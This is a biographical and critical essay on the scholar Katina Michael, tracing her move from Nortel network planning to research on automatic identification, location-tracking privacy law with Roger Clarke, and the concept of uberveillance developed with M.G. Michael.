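# Katina Michael's career: from telecommunications engineering to Wollongong, Arizona State and Sydney

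## Telecommunications engineering and a doctorate on automatic identification

Katina Michael, born in Sydney in 1976, is an Australian scholar of the social effects of technology. Most of her research concerns devices that identify, locate or watch people, from bank cards to chips under the skin. She started out as an engineer and planner at the telecommunications equipment maker Nortel Networks, where she worked from 1996 to 2001. She then spent about sixteen years at the University of Wollongong, where she took her doctorate in 2003. She became a professor at Arizona State University in August 2018, according to her *CV*, and held the post until 2024, according to the Social Cyber Institute, where she is a director. She is now professor of Strategy, Innovation and Technology at the University of Sydney Business School and, according to Technology and Society's *Katina Michael Biography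 and Abstracts* (2026), the first director of its MBA in technology and digital strategy.

### From a Sydney degree to Nortel Networks

Michael took a Bachelor of Information Technology at the University of Technology Sydney between 1994 and 1996, on a $30,000 scholarship that included two six-month company placements. She describes both placements in an early résumé, *Katina Michael*. At the lift maker Otis, in the second half of 1994, she interviewed staff about their skills and built a database for the firm's national training centre. At Andersen Consulting, in the first half of 1996, she worked on the merger of the fuel companies Caltex and Ampol, writing the programs that transferred customer, material and banking records to a new business system.

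The degree included a subject on the social implications of computers. Her main project, on the social implications of smart cards, earned 90 per cent, according to her old page at the University of Wollongong. She was therefore studying the social implications of technology before she took the engineering job.

According to her CV, she was a graduate engineer in Nortel's systems engineering department (1996–1997), then an engineer in network and systems solutions (1998–1999), then a senior network and business planner (1999–2001). Later biographies use other titles. Arizona State University's *Katina Michael* has "senior network engineer", and Technology and Society has "pre-sales engineer". "Pre-sales" is a fair description because much of her work was on tenders.

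When a telephone company was planning a network, Michael used population and business data to work out where its customers were and which services they would need. She then modelled the voice and data traffic, chose equipment that suited the terrain, listed the parts and presented the result to the client. She did much of this with geographic information systems, software that ties records to positions on a map, and says she pioneered their use in Nortel's network planning across Asia. That experience probably helps explain why location entered her research so early.

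By her own count she took part in about 100 such studies. They covered Australia, New Zealand and ten Asian markets, including China, India, Korea, the Philippines and Pakistan, with secondments to Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, China, Canada and the United States. Clients included Telstra, Optus and Vodafone in Australia, SingTel in Singapore, China Telecom, and Reliance and Bharti in India. The largest job was a bid to Telstra, which she values at US$500 million over three years and calls the biggest wireless bid ever won in the southern hemisphere. Her Wollongong timeline, *Katina Michael*, dates the win to 1998 and identifies the network as CDMA, a mobile standard of the time.

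Michael has said that these years gave her an international outlook, because she worked in countries that were opening their telephone markets to competition. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Katina Michael* (2019) she also recalled that in 1998 "we would do things like brain-computer interfaces", and that colleagues discussed the day when the mobile phone would be obsolete. She was using "we" loosely, since her own duties were in network planning. The link to such research that she has described elsewhere is that Nortel part-funded Cyborg 1.0, the 1998 experiment in which the British researcher Kevin Warwick received a chip implant. Most of her colleagues knew little about it. *Innovative Automatic Identification and Location-Based Services* (Michael and Michael, 2009) recounts that fellow engineers teased her for studying implants at all, saying "that's the stuff of the Six Million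 Dollar Man."

### From government smart cards to a whole industry

Automatic identification, or auto-ID, means recognising an object or a person by machine, without anyone keying in the details, though people still do things such as present a card or point a scanner. A bar code represents digits as a pattern of dark and light lines that an optical scanner reads. A magnetic-stripe card holds a short record, such as an account number, on a strip of magnetic material. A smart card contains a chip, so it can store more, run several applications and encrypt data. Biometrics identifies people by a bodily trait, such as a fingerprint, or a habit of behaviour, so it needs no card. Radio-frequency identification (RFID) uses a tag that responds to a reader by radio. The tag can be attached to a crate or implanted in a pet or a human arm.

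Michael first studied only one of these technologies, the smart card. In 1997, while at Nortel, she enrolled at Wollongong for a research master's degree, supervised by Robyn Lindley, on how quickly the federal government was adopting smart cards that carry several applications. In 1999 the university upgraded the project to a doctorate under Joan Cooper and Carole Alcock, and the subject grew from one kind of card to five technologies. She left industry to finish it, according to the University of Wollongong's *Technology and community*, and received the degree in 2003.

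In her thesis, *The technological trajectory of the automatic identification industry* (2003), Michael studied how auto-ID technologies develop and whether their future development can be forecast. Economists had usually approached technical change through a production function, Y = A·f(K, L), in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L, and a new technology appears only as a rise in A. This does little to explain why banks took up one kind of card and supermarkets preferred a printed label, or who had to agree before either could work.

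Michael turned to evolutionary economics, in which firms produce variants, mostly by recombining what they already know, and some variants spread while others don't. She used the "systems of innovation" framework, which centres on the firm but also studies the conditions that help or hinder it. In her version, these were organisational, institutional, economic, regulatory, social and technical. The selection environment is the surroundings that determine which variants spread. Path dependency means that earlier choices narrow later ones. Smart cards, for example, are the same size as the earlier magnetic-stripe cards because machines already had slots to fit them. A technological trajectory is the route a technology takes under these pressures.

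She applied this to case studies of bar codes, magnetic-stripe cards, smart cards, biometrics and RFID. She concluded that an auto-ID technique succeeds only if the parties involved in each dimension work with one another. She rejected the popular idea that one dominant technology supersedes the rest. In a book chapter of the same year, *Trends in the Selection of Automatic Identification Technology in Electronic Commerce Applications* (Michael, 2003), she went further and argued that competition itself encourages the technologies to coexist.

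In her thesis, Michael also expected demand for auto-ID to keep growing and the devices to move ever closer to the body, until they were embedded in it. She called a person with an embedded electrical device an electrophorus. She asked for safeguards against misuse, especially where wearable computers and implants could track people. She wanted engineers to treat ethical debate as part of inventing, despite the commercial pressure to be first to market.

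### Magnetic stripes and smart cards

The coexistence claim is easiest to judge on bank cards. The chip card is nearly as old as the magnetic stripe card. In *Smart Cards*, Michael and Michael trace it to 1968 and report that French banks were already trialling it in the early 1980s. It didn't replace the magnetic stripe, at least not for a long time, although enthusiasts expected it to. A later paper, *The hybridization of automatic identification techniques in mass market applications* (Michael, Michael and colleagues, 2006), gives the best account of why.

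Suppose a bank chose magnetic-stripe cards in the mid-1980s so that customers could withdraw cash from machines. The stripe offers little security, fraud rises, and the bank decides to switch to chips. It can't afford to replace every card at once, and its cash machines read stripes, as do shop terminals and petrol pumps. So it issues cards with both a chip and a stripe, first to new customers and then to existing ones as their old cards expire. Meanwhile, the terminals change region by region. The hybrid card is only a stopgap, but it works everywhere, and the longer the changeover lasts, the more the card becomes an unintended standard.

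Michael and colleagues call the changeover "migration" and the combination of several techniques on one device "integration". They reserve "convergence" for cases where two techniques merge, as in a smart card that communicates with its reader by radio. Their evidence shows that the process was uneven. In France every bank card had a chip, but in 1997 banks worldwide had issued fewer than 5 per cent of all smart cards. Portugal's banks introduced a card with a chip for small payments and a stripe for credit, and about a third of the roughly 7,000 new terminals could read both.

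The paper explains convincingly why an old technology persists, but it offers weaker evidence that the technology will continue to do so. It relies on the trade press, where many of the people quoted had something to sell. One of them, who said that reports of the stripe's death were "premature by at least half a century", ran a company that made magnetic-stripe equipment. The paper has no adoption curves for the five technologies and lists these curves as future work.

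Later developments supported the general claim. In 2009 magnetic stripes still dominated bank cards, as Michael and Michael (2009) report in *Magnetic-Stripe Cards*, and the bar code was still the most widespread auto-ID technique. RFID's promoters had first presented it as the bar code's replacement but came to accept that the two would be used alongside each other. The radio smart card also proved a good example. An undated trade paper, *The impact of EMV migration on the global cards payments infrastructure*, lists faster checkouts among the attractions of contactless chip cards.

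Some of the details did less well. Michael and colleagues thought bar codes would survive in developing countries that could not afford RFID, but three years later bar codes were the most common technique everywhere. In payments, the magnetic stripe did start to lose ground to chips. The same trade paper describes the move to chips as "in full swing" in most of the world, chiefly to cut fraud. Michael and colleagues had allowed for this, since they expected the stripe to keep a niche "perhaps not in banking" but in uses such as ticketing. That keeps their forecast of coexistence correct but makes it weak, because a technology that loses its main market still counts as coexisting, and few technologies vanish altogether. The useful part of the work is the account of hybrids and slow changeovers, which a bank could use in its planning.

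### The 2009 book

Michael reworked the dissertation into a book with M.G. Michael, a theologian and historian who became her main collaborator. *Innovative Automatic Identification and Location-Based Services: From Bar Codes to Chip Implants* keeps the five case studies and the innovation theory, and adds location-based services, which use the position of a person's device. Most of the research dates from 1998, when Warwick received his implant, to 2003. During that period, a family became the first to receive the VeriChip, a commercial implant for use in medical emergencies.

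The dissertation had examined innovation from the firm's side. Her work with M.G. Michael shifted the emphasis to the person who carries the card or chip, and to law, religion and philosophy. The book includes an interview with Judy Nachum, a Holocaust survivor whom the Nazis forced to wear the yellow star, as a warning of what even paper-based identification made possible. It also features Warwick, Amal Graafstra, an American who had RFID chips implanted for his own convenience, and a conversation about tracking people with dementia who wander. The Michaels accept implants that heal or replace a lost function but object to hurrying into implants for enhancement. One chapter discusses uberveillance, M.G. Michael's term for electronic surveillance inside the body.

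The book also put a date on the implant forecast. *The Auto-ID Trajectory* (Michael and Michael, 2009) set out to identify technologies that might be in wide use by 2020, and concluded that implants would "before too long" be commonplace for control, convenience and care. For identification chips in healthy people, this was wrong, or at least much too early. In January 2016, Andreas Sjöström flew from Stockholm to Paris using a chip in his hand as his boarding pass. It worked, but he was unimpressed. In Technology and Society's *Interview with Andreas Sjöström*, he criticizes such chips as a solution in search of a problem. His opinion doesn't measure uptake, but the convenience forecast depended on early adopters like him.

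Michael could base her forecast about card coexistence on what banks and shops had already bought. The Michaels based their implant forecast on university research, patents and new commercial ventures, which are better evidence of what engineers can build than of what anyone will choose. Her own thesis gives a reason to doubt the implant forecast, since it argues that a technique spreads when customers, regulators and institutions all have reason to adopt it. Sjöström, for example, already had quicker ways to board a plane than using an implant.

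## Wollongong: location tracking, privacy and the work with Roger Clarke

At Wollongong, Michael made location tracking one of her main subjects. Few healthy people wanted a chip implant, but most soon carried a mobile phone, and a phone network has to track each phone's approximate location. Michael first worked with the companies that built the technology, and within a few years she was arguing for laws to restrain it.

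The university hired Michael as a lecturer in 2002 and promoted her to senior lecturer in 2006, associate professor in 2010 and professor in November 2015, according to her CV. From 2013 to 2017 she was also associate dean international of the Faculty of Engineering and Information Sciences. She oversaw a six-person team that marketed the faculty's degrees abroad and dealt with recruitment agents in countries such as China, India and Malaysia. She was also responsible for the quality of overseas teaching, which covered more than 650 "subject instances" (separate runs of a subject), and for relations with partner campuses in Dubai, Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

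### From Nortel to location-based services

In *Control, trust, privacy, and security*, Perusco and Michael (2007) define location-based services broadly. The services may locate a person, an animal or a thing, and the device may be handheld, wearable or implanted. Both a driver's navigation system and a parolee's ankle tag fit the definition.

Michael came to location tracking from planning phone networks on digital maps at Nortel. After she left, Nortel was the customer for four software projects that her students built in 2004 and 2005, one of them a phone tracker. In 2004 she introduced a subject on location-based services, with five guest lectures from industry, and began a research programme with Andrew Corporation, a maker of telecommunications equipment. She directed the research group until 2009, with Martin Dawson as co-director. The programme brought in $50,000 in each of 2006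 and 2007. The faculty and the company jointly provided a further $5,000 for work on the ethics of location-based services.

Her largest grant of the period was $192,000 from the Australian Research Council, a government funding body, for 2008–2012, with Michael as sole chief investigator. Research Data Australia lists the project as *Toward the Regulation of the Location-Based Services Industry: Influencing Australian Government Telecommunications Policy*. According to the project description, Australians relied heavily on mobile phones and were only beginning to realise how much location information companies held about them.

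Several doctoral students worked on related questions. Holly Tootell (2007) wrote on location services and what people give up for security, and A. Aloudat (2012) on how governments could use these services in disasters. The thesis by Roba Abbas, later Michael's co-editor, *Location-based services (LBS) regulation in Australia* (2012), took a socio-technical approach, as its title indicates, which means studying a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work. Funded by the same grant, Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2015) analysed official statements from government privacy agencies and emergency agencies.

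### Five stories about control

Laura Perusco had written her honours thesis under Michael in 2005. Their joint article used scenario planning, in which researchers examine present trends, imagine a plausible future and then ask what to do about it. They presented that future in "Control Unwired", five linked short stories set in Australia.

Kate, a young lawyer, can't order a taxi late at night until her phone finds a satellite signal. Her father Colin once collapsed, so his wife makes him wear a tracking watch and keeps an RFID tag in the hem of his shirt. He lets the watch battery run out, cuts out the tag and goes for a walk. His son Scott is a parole officer who can supervise more than a hundred offenders because they have tracking implants. One of them, a convicted sex offender, gets a friend to cut the chip out of his arm, leaves it in front of the television and goes out to follow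 Kate.

Perusco and Michael conclude from this that privacy is most at risk when the authorities know nearly everything about people's movements, outsiders can break into the records, and someone has a motive to abuse them. Security is most at risk when the authorities know little, people and buildings are vulnerable, and someone has a motive to commit a crime. Removing any one condition lowers the risk. Tracking lowers the risk to security by giving the authorities more knowledge, but that knowledge is also the first condition for a loss of privacy.

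The article is strongest on how control, trust, privacy and security affect one another. Control erodes trust, as when Colin's wife watches him instead of trusting him and he responds by deceiving her. Privacy depends on security, because a break-in exposes everyone's movements. But better security also increases control, since the wearer can't take off a secure tracker, so someone who asks only for "more secure" tracking may get less freedom.

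The stories can't show how common such cases are. Perusco and Michael also infer that location services are designed to exercise control, because every service in the stories does so, but they chose the services. Their own table of users includes the voluntary user, who can switch the device off. Their main statistic comes from an American study in which about 75 per cent of electronically monitored offenders who absconded were back in custody within 24 hours. They stress the quarter who weren't, but without a figure for unmonitored offenders, neither number shows whether monitoring works.

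### Roger Clarke and dataveillance

Roger Clarke is an independent consultant in Canberra who has argued for privacy protections from within the computing profession since the early 1970s. According to UNSW's *Dr Roger Clarke*, he chaired the Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, from 2006 to 2014 and received the second Australian Privacy Medal in 2009. He continued to work with Michael long after she left Wollongong, and in 2024 they and Abbas published a study of Robodebt, a failed government information system.

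Clarke's best-known idea is dataveillance, the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate. Clarke (2021) recalls forming the word from "data" and "surveillance" for a talk in 1986, during the campaign over the Australia Card, a proposed national identity card. The *Oxford English Dictionary* found earlier uses in a 1972 law review and a 1979 newspaper. Clarke later widened the definition to include *creating* data systems to investigate or monitor people, because organisations had begun to do so.

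Clarke's central point was that watching people through their data is cheaper than watching them in person, because a computer can check records without needing staff to follow anyone. An organisation can therefore watch far more people. Clarke also distinguishes personal surveillance, which targets someone who has already attracted attention, from mass surveillance, which covers many people in order to find someone to suspect. Phones extended both kinds of surveillance to people's movements.

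### The argument for legislation

Michael and Clarke first made their joint case in a lawyers' magazine, in *Location privacy under dire threat as 'uberveillance' stalks the streets* (Michael and Clarke, 2012). *Location and Tracking of Mobile Devices* (Michael and Clarke, 2013) gives the full version, arguing from four premises that legislatures must act.

Devices reveal their location by design. A network would waste capacity if it sent every message everywhere, so each base station keeps track of the phones in its cell. A cell may have a radius of two or three kilometres, or as little as a hundred metres. Networks can narrow down a phone's location further, and many phones also work out their own position by satellite and report it to service providers.

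Skyhook, a company that located devices from nearby Wi-Fi routers, claimed an accuracy of 10 metres, but a test in Sydney found an average error of 63 metres, and median errors in three American cities ranged from 43 to 92 metres. The longer paper's caution about precision is an improvement on the 2012 article, which gave 10 metres as the average accuracy for smartphones without qualification.

Because phone tracking is cheap, it can reach more people. Clarke had earlier made the same point about data. Police could record every phone near a meeting and look for those of known activists. Michael and Clarke also expect welfare agencies, insurers and advertisers to want the data.

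*Much of the tracking is covert or needs no warrant.* Some countries let a minister or an official, rather than a judge, authorise surveillance. The paper's longest example is a company, Path Intelligence, that put receivers in shopping centres to pick up signals from shoppers' phones. It could tell the centres' owners how long people stood at a display, which shops they visited on the same trip and how often they came back. It said it collected no names or phone numbers and sold only aggregated figures, though it charged more for finer detail. Shoppers had no dealings with the company, and the only notice was a logo and web address on the equipment. Michael and Clarke point out that the individual records still existed, and that a loyalty card used at the till could link them to a name. Weekly visits to a religious bookshop would then suggest a person's faith.

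There were few safeguards against surveillance. Low prices had removed its natural limit, and Michael and Clarke have no faith in business ethics. Australia's mobile industry issued guidelines in 2010 that required customers to opt in, which Michael and Clarke dismiss as "at best 'aspirational'". As evidence, they cite another voluntary code, the Biometrics Institute's, which never had more than five subscribers from a membership of well over a hundred. Existing statutes also had gaps. For example, the European rules on location data bound telephone companies but not other firms that collected the same information.

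Under the proposed remedy, anyone who handles personal data would need either consent or legal authority. Consent would count only if it were informed, freely given and specific enough for a person to accept one use and refuse another. Parliaments could pass a law on location privacy or amend their privacy and anti-terrorism laws, but the wording should cover tracking in general, since a law about GPS would miss Wi-Fi. Industry codes could support the law but not replace it. Countries would also have to act together, because many of the companies were American. Merely requiring firms to disclose what they collect, as a 2011 US bill did, would be "close to worthless to consumers".

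### Policing, emergencies and later law

The first premise is sound, and the error figures don't undermine it. Michael and Clarke argue that inaccurate data is dangerous too, because it can place the wrong person at the scene of a crime. That is true, but it means no accuracy figure could count against their argument. The two dangers also need different remedies, with limits on collection for accurate data and rules of evidence for inaccurate data. The shopping-centre case is weaker because it rests on press reports and Path Intelligence's own publicity. An error of 63 metres would often put a shopper in the wrong shop. The company used a different technique, said to be accurate to one or two metres, but nobody had tested that claim.

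The reasoning about cost is persuasive, but the paper has no figures for what tracking costs or how many people the police track. The premise about warrants fits companies better than police, since the paper says that most democracies forbid police to track someone covertly without a warrant and that courts generally reject evidence obtained that way. It then asks why a company may do what police may not. One answer is that police can arrest people and companies can't, so the law has reason to restrict police more tightly. The company's secrecy is still objectionable, but for reasons that don't depend on the comparison with police.

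The case for tracking is strongest in emergencies. Perusco and Michael had noted that American emergency services could locate a caller to within 50 to 300 metres, and the 2012 article called tracking "very important in the emergency sector". The 2013 paper presents the American rule behind this mainly as a convenience for police. The proposal can still accommodate emergencies, since a statute could authorise a search for a caller who cannot consent. It also allows police to track a suspect on reasonable grounds with a judge's warrant. Some officers had complained that the paperwork let offenders escape, and Michael and Clarke reply that governments should speed up warrants, not abolish them. This is sensible, but they don't estimate how many crimes tracking solves or how many cases are lost to delay, so it is unclear how much their safeguards would hinder the police.

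Some later laws have strengthened location privacy, while others have weakened it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's past location records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect the same year, covers location data held by most companies and applies to foreign firms that monitor people in the EU, filling two gaps the paper had identified. Australia, however, passed a law in 2015 that makes telecommunications companies keep customers' communications records, including some location data, for two years. Agencies can usually get these records without a warrant. Michael and Clarke had warned that privacy bills often end up authorising surveillance. The warning was a good one, but it raises a problem for their argument, because the remedy they propose depends on parliaments.

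### Advocacy, a law degree and the workshops

Michael and Clarke were also campaigners when they wrote the 2013 paper. Michael joined the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation in 2008 and was its vice chair from 2012 to 2014, under Clarke for most or all of that time. The paper's case against self-regulation uses an example from their own campaign, a biometrics code that the Foundation had pressed the Privacy Commissioner to strike out. They disclose their posts, and the code's low number of subscribers is damning whoever reports it.

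Much of the legal programme was already Australian Privacy Foundation policy. The Foundation's *Location and Tracking of Individuals through their Mobile Devices* (2011), which names no author, sets similar tests for consent and adds that people must be able to withdraw it. It is more practical about storage than the paper is. A service might hold location data for seconds or minutes to work, and for hours or days to settle queries, but any further use would need fresh consent or legal authority. Michael also gave evidence to parliamentary inquiries on credit reporting and telecommunications law. From 2010 to 2016 she represented consumers on a national committee that wrote standards for forensic science.

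By then she had some legal training. Between 2007 and 2009 she took a Master of Transnational Crime Prevention in Wollongong's law faculty and earned the highest grade in the degree. Her 195-page thesis was about the British police practice of keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people they had arrested, even after a court acquitted them. Two such people, S. and Marper, lost in the British courts three times between 2002 and 2004. The European Court of Human Rights then found in their favour in *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Soothill and Francis (2009) report in *Keeping the DNA link* that all 17 judges held that blanket, indefinite retention breached the right to private life.

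Michael published two papers on the subject. *The European court of human rights ruling* (Michael, 2010) compares the British decisions with the European one and considers the reforms that followed. Its abstract gives the date of the ruling as 27 February 2008, but that was when the judges first deliberated, and they delivered the ruling on 4 December. In *The legal, social and ethical controversy of the collection and storage* (Michael, 2010), she asks how far the need for DNA in violent cases can justify collecting it from petty offenders. She stresses that DNA is circumstantial evidence, which may link a person to a place but can't prove guilt on its own.

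The court later considered convicted people in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), ruling against the police in Northern Ireland, who kept the biometric data of everyone convicted of a recordable offence indefinitely. The judges applied the principles of the Marper case (Monckton Chambers, *A policy of indefinite retention of convicts’ biometric data*, 2020). The ruling supports Michael's doubts about treating all offenders alike, though it conflicted with British legislation of 2012 that allowed such retention (Amankwaa and McCartney, *Drawing a line on data*, 2020). Michael saw DNA and location as related problems, and the 2012 article calls for parliaments to protect both by statute.

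She brought police, lawyers and technologists into the same discussion through a workshop series, the Social Implications of National Security, which she founded in 2006. The money came from the Research Network for a Secure Australia, which the Australian Research Council funded. Her CV lists ten workshops up to 2017, most of which she hosted or co-hosted:

| Year | Subject | Place |
|---|---|---|
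| 2006 | Effects of information security measures on citizens and business | Wollongong |
| 2007 | Dataveillance and uberveillance | Wollongong |
| 2008 | New technologies and evidence-based policy | Canberra |
| 2009 | Covert policing | Canberra |
| 2010 | Location-based services and other emerging technologies | Wollongong |
| 2012 | Point-of-view cameras in law enforcement | Sydney |
| 2013 | Drones in policing, security and everyday life | Toronto |
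| 2014 | Remotely piloted aircraft | Melbourne |
| 2016 | Implants in the military | Melbourne |
| 2017 | Biometrics and regulation | Sydney |

The 2009 meeting drew most directly on her own research. Its proceedings, *The Social Implications of Covert Policing* (Bronitt, Harfield and Michael, 2010), contain her paper on the Marper case and an interview with Peter Mahy, who represented the two applicants in Strasbourg. They also include *Demonstrating the potential for covert policing in the community* (Abbas, Michael and Michael, 2010), which came out of the location-services grant and used the scenario method again, this time to explore the risks when members of the community do the watching.

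## Uberveillance: the concept developed with M.G. Michael

Michael and Clarke put "uberveillance" in the titles of both their papers on phone tracking. They took the word from the theologian M.G. Michael, Katina Michael's husband and most frequent co-author. He has a doctorate from the Australian Catholic University, and his profile on the academic archive bepress also lists studies in philosophy, linguistics and government. His research subjects include the Book of Revelation. From 2005 he gave guest lectures and tutorials on information technology at Wollongong, where he was an honorary senior fellow and then an honorary associate professor in the School of Information Systems and Technology.

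### A student's question

M.G. Michael coined "uberveillance" in May 2006, at the end of a guest lecture on the consequences of innovation, when a student doing an honours project with Katina Michael asked where all this surveillance was heading. As he recalls in *On the “Birth” of Uberveillance* (2016), he wanted one term that would bring together Clarke's dataveillance, technologies such as RFID, satellite positioning and chip implants, and ideas from his reading. He took these ideas from Big Brother, the ruler in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*; the *Übermensch*, Nietzsche's superior human being; and chapter 13 of Revelation, where a beast makes people take a mark on the hand or forehead and nobody without it can buy or sell. He also drew on Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, who used "technique" for the whole set of methods by which a society pursues maximum efficiency, and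 he meant "uberveillance" to be the equivalent term for watching people.

Biographies differ on who should be credited with "uberveillance". The bepress profile credits Katina Michael and her husband, M.G. Michael, with introducing both that term and "electrophorus", her thesis's word for a person with an embedded device. The author note in Michael and Michael (2022) credits uberveillance to him alone. He certainly coined the term. Katina Michael attributed the definition to him in her *Welcome* to a 2007 workshop on the subject, and their joint *A Note on Überveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2007) dates the term to his presentation of May 2006. They developed the idea together and are both named on the main papers that define and defend it.

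The Macquarie Dictionary, a standard dictionary of Australian English, added "uberveillance" in 2008. It defines the word as "an omnipresent electronic surveillance" that depends on technology for embedding "surveillance devices in the human body". The word was also a candidate for the dictionary's 2008 word of the year, as McIlwain, Michael and Michael (2009) reported in *Vote 1 uberveillance*.

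### Two meanings

Police who follow or film people at a protest march are conducting surveillance, which Clarke defines as systematically investigating or monitoring what people do or communicate. If they search the marchers' bank and phone records instead, that is dataveillance. A marcher who films the police is practising sousveillance, or watching from below, an idea that Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable cameras, conceived in 1995. Uberveillance in the dictionary's sense would need a device inside the marcher's body that reported to the police day and night, long after the march ended.

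The Michaels also use the word in a broader sense, which concerns what an observer does with data about a person and doesn't require an implant. *Toward a state of Überveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2010) describes uberveillance as combining who a person is with where they are and when, to work out why they act, what will result and even how they plan to act. The conclusion may be a prediction or an explanation of something already done.

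Tracking someone all day through their phone is not uberveillance in the dictionary's sense, because the phone is outside the body. It becomes uberveillance in the wider sense as soon as someone links the location record to a name and draws a conclusion from it, for example that a woman who spends every Tuesday morning at a cancer clinic must be ill.

A heart implant that sends readings to a hospital, but no location, is the reverse case. It is inside the body and always on, so it comes close to the dictionary's sense, though few people would call it a surveillance device while only the patient's doctors see the readings. It fails the wider test because it doesn't report where the patient is. But its readings can support inferences about what the patient did. After a house fire in Ohio in 2016, police obtained the owner's pacemaker data under a warrant. A cardiologist thought it highly improbable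 that a man in his condition had packed and carried out his belongings as he described, and prosecutors charged him with arson. The Michaels' list of who, where and when is therefore too short, since heart rate and time were enough to cast doubt on his account.

### From boxes to bodies

Katina Michael forecast in her thesis that identification devices would move ever closer to the body, and the argument for taking uberveillance seriously starts with this trend. Tags had already spread from goods to animals. In *The Paradox of the Uberveillance Equation*, an article written after a United Nations forum in 2016, M.G. Michael says he watched the European Union introduce electronic identification for animals and expected the devices to reach people. The VeriChip, a medical identification implant, seemed to him to confirm that expectation.

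Next, the monitoring becomes constant. People can leave a card or a phone at home, but an implant is, in the Michaels' phrase, "always with you" as well as "always on". The Michaels argue that even an unbroken record doesn't give the observer complete knowledge, because it leaves out most of what was going on around the person. Their article for the magazine *Quadrant*, *Uberveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2009), quotes the transport researcher Marcus Wigan's remark that "context is all". For example, a nurse who visits a drug user every evening leaves much the same trail as a dealer. Whoever reads the trail has to guess which it is, and may guess wrongly or be misled by someone who has altered the data.

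The last part of this argument is the best, and it applies equally well to phones. The step from implants to constant monitoring is much weaker. Epicenter, a Stockholm office complex, began offering chip implants to its workers in 2015. According to the World Economic Forum's *Employees at this Swedish company can get a microchip inserted* (2017), these chips use the same short-range radio as contactless bank cards and pass a small amount of data to a reader a few centimetres away. They can record that someone opened a door but can't track that person down the street. An implant that did so would need its own power, a way to find its position and a transmitter. For now, phones are far better trackers, even though their owners can put them down.

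Clarke points out that correct inferences about people's attitudes, intentions and associates threaten them, as false ones do. More accurate data therefore wouldn't solve the problem or remove the case for restraint. M.G. Michael's 2016 article partly addresses this danger. He argues that people under constant scrutiny censor themselves and lose the freedom to act spontaneously, and compares modern life to a theatre in which cameras compel everyone to play a part. His evidence is what writers and academics have said about self-censorship, which shows that the worry is real but not how much behaviour changes. He also says that the loss of privacy outweighs the gain in security, but he doesn't measure either.

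### Clarke's keynote

The Michaels gave the idea its first large public discussion at the second of Katina Michael's national security workshops, in Wollongong on 29 October 2007. Seventy-three people registered. The proceedings, *From Dataveillance to Überveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society* (Michael and Michael, 2007), include papers on electronic passports, satellite tracking and police access to stored messages. According to the Research Network for Secure Australia's *Foreword* (2007), the organisers wanted to know what citizens would give up for security. Few of the people best placed to argue for such sacrifices seem to have attended. When the organisers asked what the day had lacked, the replies included more security practitioners and greater involvement from the intelligence community.

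Clarke gave the keynote, which he later published as Clarke's *What is Uberveillance?*. The German *über* and the French *sur* both mean "over", so "uberveillance" taken literally adds nothing to "surveillance". Clarke considered what else the prefix might mean and found three senses, which Clarke (2013) restates in an interview with M.G. Michael:

- Surveillance across all space and time, on behalf of an organisation that sees everything and perhaps knows everything, at least about a particular person or object. Clarke calls this reading "apocalyptic", though he adds that it is "regrettably, not unrealistic".
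- Exaggerated surveillance, which goes too far or has too little justification.
- Master surveillance, in which an organisation brings together information from several separate streams.

None of the three requires an implant. The first conflicts with the Michaels' argument, because they doubt that omnipresent surveillance would ever provide complete knowledge. The second is more a judgement than a definition, since two people could agree on every fact about a camera network and still disagree about whether it was excessive. The third is close to the Michaels' wider sense.

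Clarke responded with eight "counterveillance principles", which he sets out again in *The Regulation of Surveillance* (2012). Under these principles, independent experts would test a surveillance technology before anyone relied on its makers' claims. The sponsor would publish the scheme's aims and enough of its design for outsiders to judge whether it could work. It would also have to show that the benefits outweighed the harm and let the public take part in a formal evaluation. Designers would build in independent controls and allow people to use pseudonyms or remain anonymous where possible. Clarke also wanted a moratorium on new deployments and wanted parliaments to repeal most of the security powers they had passed in the previous five years.

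He didn't regard surveillance as evil in itself, and his keynote included examples of beneficial uses. He also accepted that police had some difficulties. Warrants tied to fixed telephone lines made little sense once suspects had mobiles, so he proposed warrants that named a person instead of a number. These are reasonable tests for a government camera network or a biometric passport. They fit implants less well, because someone who buys a chip to open the office door isn't proposing a scheme to evaluate.

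Clarke had less hope for sousveillance as a remedy. The American writer David Brin had argued that freedom would be safer if everyone could watch everyone, including the police. Clarke called this "fanciful" because it would require powerful organisations to open their control rooms to the public, and they seldom give up power voluntarily. That is a fair objection to relying on sousveillance alone, but his own principles and the location law he later proposed with Michael also depend on parliaments he thought apathetic.

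### Few implants, many phones

Human chip implants are still rare. Sweden is the country best known for them, but even at Epicenter only about 150 of some 2,000 workers had one by April 2017. Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2018) put the national total at more than 4,000. Snopes' *Will an Implanted Microchip Replace Cards as Vaccine Passports?* reported 6,000 as the pandemic entered its third year, or roughly one Swede in 1,750.

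The most recent figures are unreliable. A blog post, *Sweden's Microchip Trend and Cashless Society* (2025), says that several thousand Swedes have implants and that the trend peaked years ago. Cykeo, a company that sells RFID equipment, puts the number at over 4,000 in 2025, but its estimate for 2019 is lower than the radio station's for 2018. The total for 2025–2026 is uncertain, but all these sources put it in the thousands, in a country of more than ten million people. M.G. Michael wrote in 2016 that most people in the debate expected an "uberveillance society" sooner rather than later. Ten years later, there is little sign of one, if the term means a society in which most people have chip implants.

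The Michaels have a partial answer, because they never said that uberveillance had fully arrived. Their book chapter *Uberveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2009) calls it an emerging concept and treats the implant as its "ultimate implementation", so phones and wearable cameras count as stages on the way. Katina Michael used the word this way in *Are We Ready to Live In An Uberveillance Society?* (Hayes and Michael, 2013), a university news item about Google Glass, the glasses with a built-in camera. She suggested that implantable cameras might come next. But no number of failed implant ventures could count against this answer.

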